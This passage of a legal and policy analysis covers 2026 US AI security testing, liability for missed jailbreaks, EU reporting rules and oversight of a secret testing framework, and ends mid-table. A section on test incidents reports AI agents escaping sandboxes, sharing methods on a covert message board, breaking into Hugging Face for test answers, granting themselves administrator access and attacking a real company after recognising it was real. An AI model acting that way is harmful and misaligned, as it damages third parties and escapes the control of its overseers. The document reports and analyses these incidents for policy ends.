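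The episode also shows how much depends on the NSA's choices. The agency learned about weaknesses that could help it read other countries' messages and publicly urged everyone to move to stronger encryption. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected. Under the 2017 rules, however, flaws in NSA-approved cryptography go to the NSA, which then submits them for review. No public record shows whether these weaknesses went through that process or whether the agency may use them in the meantime.

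### Europe's reporting duties

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of products with digital elements sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in those products that they know attackers are actively exploiting. The maker must send a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. It must also inform affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

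| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Participants may report to the clearinghouse | A flaw found with AI | None made public |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | US agencies report to a review process, which may decide to tell the maker | A new flaw that is not public | Where possible, seven business days after a decision to disclose |
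| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker reports to a national team and ENISA, and informs users | Active exploitation | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or workaround |

The European duty would not apply to most of the flaws that models find, because nobody is known to have exploited them. It also does not require an AI developer to tell a software maker what its model found. In an open letter in October 2023, dozens of security experts warned that governments could misuse the reports for intelligence or surveillance, and that storing them in one place would attract hackers. Gold Eagle now raises the same worries. The European act lets national teams delay sharing a report for security reasons, which limits how many people see it but doesn't bar the authorities that receive it from using it.

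Volunteer projects that make no money from their software are largely outside the act. If attackers exploited a flaw in curl, the companies that sell affected products that contain curl, such as car and television makers, would have to report it. Each would have 24 hours from learning about the attacks, even if curl's volunteers had not yet written a fix.

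## Who is liable for a missed flaw

Suppose a US agency tests a new model for 30 days and misses a universal jailbreak. A private evaluator working for the developer misses it too. The developer releases the model, and a criminal uses the jailbreak to get the model's help breaking into a hospital. The criminal gets in through a vulnerability in the hospital's patient records software. A scanning firm had searched that software with a different AI model and reported no serious flaws.

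The attack costs the hospital $20 million in repairs and cancelled operations. One patient suffers a permanent injury because doctors cannot see her allergy records. The criminal is liable for all of this but will probably never pay, so the hospital and the patient look for someone else to sue.

No court appears to have decided who is liable when government security testing misses a flaw in an AI model. The best guides are decisions about aircraft, vaccines, medical devices and other products that someone inspected before they caused harm.

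Liability depends largely on the kind of harm. In most US states, a victim who has lost only money and has no contract with the company at fault has little chance of recovering damages for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The patient avoids that problem because she was physically injured, but she might sue the hospital first. A mother in Alabama sued Springhill Medical Center after a ransomware attack there in 2019, alleging that staff had lost access to heart readings that could have saved her baby.

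### The US government

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits, with exceptions, over injuries that federal employees cause in the course of their work, as the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* explains. The claimant must show that a private person who did the same thing would be liable under state law.

In many states, a private inspector can be liable under the "Good Samaritan" rule, which requires anyone who takes on a safety check for someone else to do it with reasonable care. Outsiders who suffer physical harm can sue if carelessness increased their risk, if the inspector took over a duty that someone else owed them, or if someone relied on the check. If the developer would have released the same model without a government test, the hospital and the patient would struggle to show that the test increased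 their risk.

The bigger obstacle is an exception for discretionary functions. The U.S. Code excludes claims based on how an agency used its discretion, or on its failure to use it, even if the agency abused that discretion.

In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the exception to safety inspections. A lavatory fire on a Boeing 707 had killed 124 of the 135 people on board. The airline and the victims' families argued that a federal agency had been careless when it certified the plane's design in 1958, because the lavatory's towel bin could not contain a fire as the rules required.

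The Court ruled unanimously for the government. The manufacturer had the duty to make the aircraft meet the rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with fewer than 400 engineers, only spot-checked its work. How much to check was a policy choice about how to use limited staff. The exception also protected the employees who carried out the spot checks.

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court set a limit in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). At two months old, Kevan Berkovitz was given an oral polio vaccine that gave him polio and left him almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that one agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving the required safety data, and that another had knowingly released an unsafe batch despite a policy of blocking such batches.

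The Court let the case proceed. It first asked whether the employees had a choice, because an employee has no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. If they had a choice, the next question was whether it involved a judgement about public policy.

The claim against the testing agency would therefore depend on why its staff missed the jailbreak. If they tried 20 methods out of hundreds because they had only 30 days, their choice would resemble the FAA's spot checks, and the government would probably win. If a written rule told them to try every jailbreak on a list and they skipped some, the victims could rely on *Berkovitz*.

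If the agency had found the jailbreak but forgot to report it, *Indian Towing* (1955) might support a claim against the government. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the government could choose whether to run a lighthouse, but could face a lawsuit if it then let the light fail. Forgetting to send a report, like letting the light fail, involves no policy judgement.

An honest technical mistake is harder to classify, such as when testers try the right jailbreak but misread the result. *Berkovitz* left open whether the exception would protect a wrong finding that a vaccine met the standards. The victims could argue that reading a test result involves science, not policy. But in *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim about an FAA inspector's certification of an individual aircraft.

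Victims could not enforce any rights under Executive Order 14409, because section 5(c) rules them out, but they could still bring claims under other laws. The order also prescribes no specific test steps, so it gives victims no mandatory rule to rely on. The unpublished framework might contain such a rule, but the government could try to keep it out of court. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, and the Supreme Court let the government withhold its accident report as a military secret.

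The act also excludes claims based on misrepresentation, according to the LSU Law Center, so the hospital could not base its claim on an official's statement that the safeguards were strong. FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 2680* lists another exception for "any claim arising in a foreign country", so a British or Canadian hospital could not sue under the act.

### The AI developer

The developer built the safeguards and chose the release date, so it is a more promising target for a lawsuit. The patient could argue that the developer was negligent in releasing the model when it did. She could also argue that the model was a defective product, in which case many states would not require her to prove negligence. US courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies,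 but that ruling concerned the design of its app.

A developer sued over a missed flaw would blame the criminal who exploited it. Courts often accept that defence when the crime was hard to foresee, but not when the company's conduct was careless because it risked that very crime. A developer that tests for months whether its model can help hackers will have trouble arguing that a hack was unforeseeable.

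It would have a better defence if the criminal could have done the same with another model. Tests like those Anthropic ran on other models after the Fable 5 bypass could show a court that the jailbreak made no difference to the hospital.

Liability would also depend on what the developer knew. If the agency found signs of a jailbreak on day 20 and the developer launched anyway, the agency's report would be some of the best evidence against the developer. A test can therefore increase a developer's legal risk while making the model safer. Publishing the weakness on launch day, as Anthropic did with UK AISI's partial jailbreak of Fable 5, warns customers but also proves that the company knew about it.

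### Does government testing protect the developer?

A company that passes a government review can sometimes argue that federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state claims against it. Two Supreme Court decisions on medical products show when this argument succeeds.

A balloon catheter made by Medtronic burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure, and he sued the company. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter through its most demanding review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. Congress had barred states from adding safety requirements for such devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that Riegel could not bring his claims about the design and label because they would impose such requirements.

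Diana Levine lost much of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), she won her case against the drug's manufacturer even though the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. Congress had not barred state claims over prescription drugs, and the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency's permission.

Voluntary AI testing is closer to *Wyeth*, and gives the developer even less protection. The agency approves nothing, and the order contains no clause overriding state negligence law. The developer is also free to improve its safeguards at any time, as OpenAI did repeatedly after AISI's tests of GPT-5.5. Congress could change this by passing a law that protected developers of tested models from lawsuits.

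The government contractor defence is also unlikely to help. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter co-pilot drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier avoids liability for a design defect if three conditions are met:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
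2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

A model for the general public would normally fail the first condition, because the developer designs the safeguards and the government only tests them. The defence fits a model that a company builds to detailed military specifications much better, but a company that hid a known jailbreak from the government would still fail the third condition.

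Testing may still help the developer persuade a jury that it took reasonable care, especially if the testers had enough time and the company fixed the flaws they found. Refusing a test could make that harder. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become "de facto standards of care". A jury might then ask why one developer refused a test that its competitors accepted.

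### The FTC's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against a developer before an attack happens. It opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

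On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas. Each runs to more than 50 pages and requests documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson told CBS News that the subpoenas concerned potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas gather evidence for a possible lawsuit and do not accuse either company of breaking the law.

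The FTC can challenge deceptive or unfair practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, even if the company did not intend it to. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

The request for marketing materials lets investigators compare what a company told customers with what its own tests found. Suppose a developer advertised its safeguards as "government tested" when officials had only measured the model's hacking ability with the safeguards off. The claim could be literally true and still mislead customers. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) tells technology resellers not to treat participation in testing as a "government seal of approval".

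The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design. An FTC case could therefore change how developers describe and build their safeguards.

It would probably not compensate the hospital, which cannot sue under the FTC Act. Some state consumer laws allow private lawsuits, and state officials can also sue. On the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

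### The private evaluator

The evaluator has a contract with the developer but none with the hospital. If the contract required 200 hours of attacks and the evaluator did 50, the developer could sue the evaluator. The hospital would need to show that the evaluator also owed a duty to parties outside the contract.

US courts have long been reluctant to find such a duty for financial losses. In a 1931 case about an accounting firm, the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A similar concern applies to AI evaluators, because a criminal could use one missed jailbreak to attack any number of organisations.

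An evaluator takes on more risk if it publicly endorses a product. In 1969 a California appeals court let a shopper sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal. If advertising for the model named the evaluator, a customer who relied on it would have a better claim. The hospital in this case never used the model, so it did not rely on anything the evaluator said.

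The best-known European case involves faulty breast implants. In 2008, Elisabeth Schmitt received implants in Germany made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. French authorities later discovered that the company had been using industrial silicone. The company became insolvent, so Schmitt sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified its quality system. TÜV had made eight announced visits in about ten years but had not examined the company's business records or tested the implants.

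In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits or to examine products and records. But once it has evidence that a product may break the rules, it must take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The court left compensation to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women.

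European law gave TÜV a formal role that voluntary AI evaluators lack, so the evaluators' duty to outsiders is probably weaker. The court's treatment of warning signs would still be a sensible standard for them. An evaluator that tries many attacks and finds nothing has done its job, but one that gets halfway to a universal jailbreak should keep going or report its partial result.

Contracts can shift the cost of a lawsuit through an indemnity, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. A small evaluator, for example, may ask the developer to pay if an outsider sues. A government tester can rarely make the developer the same promise, because federal law generally forbids agencies from accepting open-ended liabilities without money from Congress.

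If the evaluator were a government contractor, the Federal Tort Claims Act would not make the government liable for the evaluator's mistakes, because the act excludes contractors. The evaluator might also be immune if it had followed valid government instructions.

### The software maker and the scanning firm

The hospital does have a contract with the maker of its records software, but may recover little from it. Commercial licences often limit the maker's liability to the fees paid over the previous year. Under such a limit, a hospital that pays $300,000 a year could recover at most 1.5% of its $20 million loss.

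Courts in many states will not enforce a limit on liability in cases of gross negligence, a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence. Delta Air Lines made that argument against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update disrupted its flights in July 2024. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed most of Delta's claims to proceed, including one for gross negligence. The hospital might argue the same if the maker had ignored a report of the vulnerability for months, but its case would be weaker if nobody had known about the flaw.

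Volunteer projects such as curl provide their code without warranty. If the flaw were in a free component, the hospital's claim would be against the company that put the component into a commercial product.

European patients will soon have a stronger claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

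Several of the directive's rules are relevant to the hospital attack. Courts must consider cybersecurity when they decide whether a product is defective. A criminal's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the maker owes the victim, and the maker cannot use a contract to exclude liability. But it can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A clean scan might support that defence, but only weakly, because another scanner might have found the flaw.

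The directive helps the patient but not the hospital, because only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as death, injury or damage to private property. It also excludes free software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Vulnerable records software is much more clearly defective than an AI model that one user has found a way to jailbreak.

The scanning firm's liability depends partly on who hired it. If the hospital hired the firm, the hospital can sue under the contract, but the contract probably limits damages and requires the firm only to search for flaws. If the software maker hired the firm, the hospital faces the same problem as with the private evaluator.

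Missing a flaw also does not prove that the firm was careless. A scanning firm that missed a flaw like the serious curl one of September 2026, which several other tools also missed, could reasonably argue that any competent firm might have missed it. Its defence would be weaker if it had searched the wrong version of the program or skipped files that its report listed as covered. The firm also takes on less legal risk if its report says "we found no serious vulnerabilities" rather than "this software is secure".

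Insurance may settle much of this outside court. The hospital's cyber policy could pay for repairs and lost income, and the insurer could then sue whoever was at fault. Insurers brought a similar suit in a second crash case that the Supreme Court decided together with *Varig*. Testers and scanning firms can buy professional liability cover, but exclusions may limit it. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general business policies.

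### When the test itself does the damage

In the hospital case, a criminal did the damage. In several incidents in 2026, AI models damaged other companies' systems while their developers were testing the models.

The most serious incident began with an OpenAI test of AI models' hacking skills in July. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and given the models a sealed environment, where they could only install software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the AI agents exploited the package service to reach the internet and used it as a message board to share their methods. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data, to look for answers to the test, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

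If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would not have to overcome the argument that a criminal's choice caused the harm. The main question would be whether OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in. OpenAI could argue that its models had used vulnerabilities nobody knew about. But in late May, an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with an outage in early July did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the package service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

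Incomplete cleanup may also have made matters worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, another internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside evaluator. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did.

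In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

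Anthropic and Irregular could both be liable to the victims, and their contract would determine how they divided the cost. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to making repairs but does not admit legal liability. The models got into the victims' systems by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, so the companies could argue that the victims' poor security should reduce any damages.

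In August, Meta disclosed a similar incident, in which its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes after Irregular misconfigured a test, as Nolan reported. Irregular had now been the evaluator in both developers' accidents. After the first disclosure, any developer or evaluator that failed to check its internet connections would find it harder to argue that such an accident was unforeseeable.

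Hacking law fits less well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over unauthorised access if they lose at least $5,000, but it generally requires intent. Courts have not settled whether a company "intends" what its agent does against instructions. The act also rules out claims for negligently designed software, so the hospital could not use it to sue the developer or the software maker.

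Criminal enforcement is a further risk. Section 4 of the June order directed the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". Ropes & Gray advises companies to check whether their agents' behaviour could count as exceeding authorised access.

OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic described helping the affected organisations with repairs, but neither company's first account of its incident mentioned compensation.

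Government testers can cause the same harm. Nolan reported that the models in the UK AI Security Institute's July incident created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to real people. The institute had switched off key cyber safeguards for the test.

People can sue the British government for its employees' negligence, and Britain has no exact equivalent of the American exception for discretionary functions. British courts are reluctant to hold public bodies liable for failing to stop criminals, but they are less reluctant when the body itself caused the harm. People harmed by the institute's own agents would therefore have a better case than a hospital whose attacker used a jailbreak the institute had missed.

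The same distinction could matter in the United States. Choosing to run a realistic test with internet access looks like a policy decision, while leaving a connection open by mistake looks more like the failure to keep the lighthouse lit.

### Should the law protect testers?

Even careful testers miss flaws, and the damage can far exceed their fee. Suppose an evaluator charges $200,000 for a test and has a 2% chance of having to pay $20 million for a missed flaw. Its expected liability is $400,000, twice the fee. Firms facing that risk would stop testing, raise their prices or agree to look for very little. They might also write vague reports, which would make the tests less useful.

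Government testers can also argue that liability would discourage testing. An agency with few staff has to decide which models to test and how deeply. If a court could second-guess each choice after an attack, the agency might not test at all, and the public would be worse off.

However, protecting a tester from liability can leave the victim with part of the loss. In some states, a jury can assign part of the blame to someone the victim cannot sue, and the defendants do not have to cover that part. If a jury assigned 10% of the blame for the hospital's loss to an immune agency, the hospital could lose $2 million of its award.

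Private evaluators also have a reason to please the developers that pay them, and the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few pressures against doing so. Government testers already have broad protection from lawsuits. The Institute for Justice's *Federal Tort Claims Act* argues that courts have stretched the discretionary exception beyond what Congress intended. The institute represented a family whose home the FBI raided by mistake. In June 2025 the Supreme Court revived the family's lawsuit but held that a special rule for police misconduct does not override the discretionary exception, according to SCOTUSblog's *Martin v. United States*.

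Congress has partly shielded companies from liability before. The SAFETY Act of 2002 requires a company that sells approved anti-terrorism technology to carry insurance, and it caps the company's liability for a terrorist attack at the amount of that insurance. Victims can still recover something, and the company knows its maximum loss.

A similar shield could cover AI testers who honestly miss a flaw, provided they publish what they set out to test and follow their own procedures. It should not cover testers who conceal a known flaw or let their agents attack other people's computers, because preventing those harms is much easier than finding every jailbreak.

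| Party | Legal route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Negligence claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act | The exception for discretionary decisions, unless testers broke a mandatory rule |
| AI developer | Negligence or product liability | Proving that the jailbreak made a difference; for the hospital, recovering purely financial losses |
| Private evaluator | Negligence; breach of contract if the developer sues | No contract with the hospital and probably no duty to it |
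| Software maker | Breach of contract or negligence; the Product Liability Directive for injured people in the EU | Limits on liability in the licence; the directive does not cover the hospital's losses |
| Scanning firm | Breach of contract if the hospital hired it; otherwise negligence | Showing that a competent scan would have found the flaw |
| Developer or evaluator whose test harms others | Negligence; possibly hacking law | Proving that the harm was foreseeable, or that anyone intended the access |

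## Who checks the testing programmes

Lawsuits for damages rarely reach government testers, so others have to check their work. In the United States, Congress, auditors, judges, journalists and outside experts can each see part of the programme. By early December 2026, none of them had published the framework behind it or publicly explained why the testers missed the Fable 5 bypass.

### Congress

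Congress has the strongest oversight powers. A committee can subpoena officials and companies, question them in private about classified tests and recommend cutting an agency's budget. But the majority party's committee chairs usually control subpoenas, and most of the lawmakers asking for answers have been Democrats in a Republican Congress.

On 3 August five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six senior officials, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They asked what standards the administration uses to restrict a model, which laws allow it to do so, whether outside experts can help with the benchmark, and how a company can appeal. They also asked what legal authority officials have when they informally request changes to a model while a company faces possible export controls, and how they record such requests.

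In October two Democratic senators asked the administration about industry influence on the framework, as Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. None of their nine questions was about how often the tests miss flaws. The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, but no reply appears to be public.

### Government auditors and inspectors general

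The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, can examine whether a federal programme works. It can demand an agency's records and sue if the agency refuses, though the president can block a suit over some records, including those on foreign intelligence. GAO has much less access to a developer's files, because its right to see company records usually depends on a federal contract.

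Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and can subpoena documents from companies, so they are better placed than GAO to reconstruct a failed test. The Commerce Department's inspector general can examine CAISI and the export-control office. The NSA also has an inspector general, but the White House offices that handled the framework do not.

Two things weaken oversight by inspectors general. The defense secretary can stop the department's inspector general from auditing intelligence matters, but must then explain the decision to Congress. President Trump also dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's, which gives the others a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Neither GAO nor any inspector general appears to have published a review of the 2026 testing programme.

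### Courts

A judge can make the government justify a decision, but only if someone sues. Developers would have the best claims, but they need officials' goodwill for their next model. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's supply chain label but apparently not over the export controls on Fable 5. Legion Legaltech sued over the controls, and the government lifted them a week later.

Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law courts normally use to overturn arbitrary agency decisions. A challenger would probably have to show that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

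### The lawsuit over the framework

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency can withhold certain kinds of records, and a judge can inspect disputed pages in private.

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August 2026, and the agencies had ten days to decide whether to speed up the request. On the tenth day, the National Cyber Director's office replied that limited resources would delay its answer, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). The office's quarterly report lists 144 backlogged requests and 110 processed that quarter (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about four months, long enough for developers to release several new models.

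The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out of the programme can't find out why. The group did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. Its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asks the court to order a search for the records by 15 September and their release, with an index of anything withheld, by 30 September.

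The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but almost everything except the names of two officials was redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 15 September, Protect Democracy and the government told the court that the group had narrowed its request to four things: the framework's text, the terms for joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October, the government withheld everything it had found.

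Even so, the index of withheld records shows, according to Bot Mutiny, that 28 of the 30 are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government cited only a draft executive order from May as the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle, and it listed no terms for joining Gold Eagle.

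The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names come from developers' confidential customer lists. The second argument is reasonable for the names but doesn't justify keeping the rules for choosing partners secret. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. Judges usually defer to the government on classified material, so Protect Democracy has a better chance of getting any unclassified parts of the framework.

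### Journalists and outside experts

Most public knowledge of the framework comes from journalists, who can't compel anyone to talk. Politico reported that Washington had asked developers to keep new models from British testers, and the administration reversed the request weeks later. It is unclear whether the publicity caused the reversal. Anonymous officials choose what to leak, so press reports are a poor substitute for the framework's text.

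Outside experts can do more when a developer gives them access. OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. According to Protect Democracy, they reconstructed events from about 1,300 agent transcripts and found that roughly 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board had joined the attack. They published their analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report and about six weeks after the incident. No comparable investigation exists of the tests that missed the Fable 5 bypass.

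More outside audits may follow. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that top AI executives signed an accord on model safety with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is not binding, and auditors hired by the companies would check the companies' work, not the government's.

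### What the government could safely publish

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the tests themselves, since developers could tune their models to them, and for unfixed jailbreaks. But it can also hide mistakes, favours to particular companies and pressure on others. Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential but said the government must disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the right, to Public Citizen, on the left.

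Much of what they want would be of little use to an attacker:

| Material | Risk of publishing it | When it could be public |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and the exact threshold | Developers could tune models to them | After testers stop using them |
| Jailbreaks | Attackers could copy them | After a fix, if close variations also fail |
| Procedures, deadlines and appeals | Low | Now |
| Numbers of tests, flaws found and flaws missed | Low, if each figure covers several models | Once a year |
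| Criteria for trusted partners | Some applicants might disguise their ownership or purpose | Now |
| Names of trusted partners | Attackers could target them, and competitors would learn who a developer's customers are | Perhaps after the model's public release |
| Official requests to delay or limit a release | A request could hint at an unfixed flaw | When the delay ends |

The number of missed flaws would be especially useful. Suppose testers found six serious jailbreaks across ten models, and within a year other people found four more of the kind the testers had been asked to look for. The testers would have found 60% of the known total. The true share would be lower if some jailbreaks were still undiscovered, but tracking the figure over time would show whether testing was improving without revealing any test tasks.

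### Is the programme a licensing system?

A licensing system normally bans people from acting without permission, lets an authority refuse permission and punishes anyone who goes ahead anyway. The administration says its programme is voluntary, and the June order disclaims any mandatory licence.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the early-access arrangement is a licensing system in practice. He says it developed through several steps, and that the government now decides what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. He cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" to launch GPT-5.6 widely. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* makes a similar argument about incentives, noting that the government also helps choose the trusted partners.

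Conner's description fits GPT-5.6 well but Fable 5 less well, because Anthropic apparently launched Fable 5 without waiting for approval and officials acted only afterwards, under a different law. The officials' order then gave other developers a reason to seek approval before launching. The 28 messages about trusted partners also suggest that officials were deciding who could use a model early.

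For the most capable closed American models, Conner's account is therefore closer to how the programme works than the administration's. Conner's account doesn't apply to open-weight models, which the framework excluded in August. A formal licensing system would also usually give developers published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a way to appeal, and the public can't see any of these in this programme.

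Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. He objects to one president having this power without outside checks. In his hypothetical example, the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders can't rule out such favouritism while the list of partners is secret.

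### The NSA sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists objects to the double role of the NSA's director, who helps set the classified threshold and also judges models against it. If the threshold is too low, the government will review models that pose little danger, and their developers will probably complain. A threshold that is too high is riskier, because a dangerous model will skip the review and people outside the government may never know. The NSA may prefer a low threshold, since its deputy director has said it wants access to every model. It also has a further conflict of interest because it wants to keep some software flaws secret.

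An agency that both designs a benchmark and tests models with it can quickly update the benchmark when results show it is outdated, which matters when models master new tests within months. But an outside assessor could check the results without taking over the benchmark's design.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department give this job to federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term technical work for the government. They include the MITRE National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

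The centres have secure facilities and don't depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds much of their work, so they would be more independent of Anthropic or OpenAI than of the NSA. Staffing could also be a problem. Moussouris considers CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordinator housed at the Software Engineering Institute, too short of analysts for Gold Eagle.

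### Would the proposed remedies have helped with Fable 5?

An extra assessor might not have found Amazon's bypass before the launch, since UK AISI, private firms and bug hunters had already attacked the safeguards and apparently missed it. The threshold was not the problem either, because nobody doubted that the model was highly capable.

After 11 June, the assessor could have given weaker models the same task to see whether they found the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic later did itself. War on the Rocks blames the episode on the lack of a trusted, standard process, which left officials to choose between two companies' accounts. An assessor that neither company paid could have provided a third account, perhaps within days.

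The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, such as running critical infrastructure. These criteria alone might not have settled the dispute over the South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic added to Project Glasswing, because the company would probably have qualified by its function. The criteria would also need a rule on foreign ties. If that rule had been public, Anthropic could have checked the company against it before giving it access, and officials would have had a clearer basis for objecting.

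Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. A time limit might have helped most with Fable 5. Federal courts' emergency orders usually expire after 14 days unless a judge extends them. Under the same limit, the export controls would have ended on 26 June, four days earlier than they did, unless the government had persuaded a judge to extend them.

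A judge could have asked for evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers capabilities that weaker models did not, and could have heard any classified evidence in private. Judges often defer to the government on national security, so Anthropic might still have lost. A congressional override would probably have been too slow for an 18-day dispute.

The five senators want a process written into law, and asked whether companies currently get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and a way to appeal. Those rights would have given Anthropic more than 90 minutes to respond. But a long notice period would be dangerous if a jailbreak were helping criminals attack hospitals. A law could allow immediate restrictions in such cases and require a hearing within a few days.

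These remedies deal mainly with how the government restricts a model, and none requires testers to explain why they missed a flaw. The National Transportation Safety Board is a useful precedent from aviation. It investigates crashes and can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration's inspections as well as the airline.

The United States had a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. In 2024 it published a critical report on a breach of Microsoft's email service. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI has called for mandatory incident reporting, with the power to investigate serious cases. Investigators would need the government's test records as well as the developer's to explain a missed jailbreak.

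### Bills before Congress

Several proposals would replace parts of the voluntary programme with law:

| Proposal | Main provision | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
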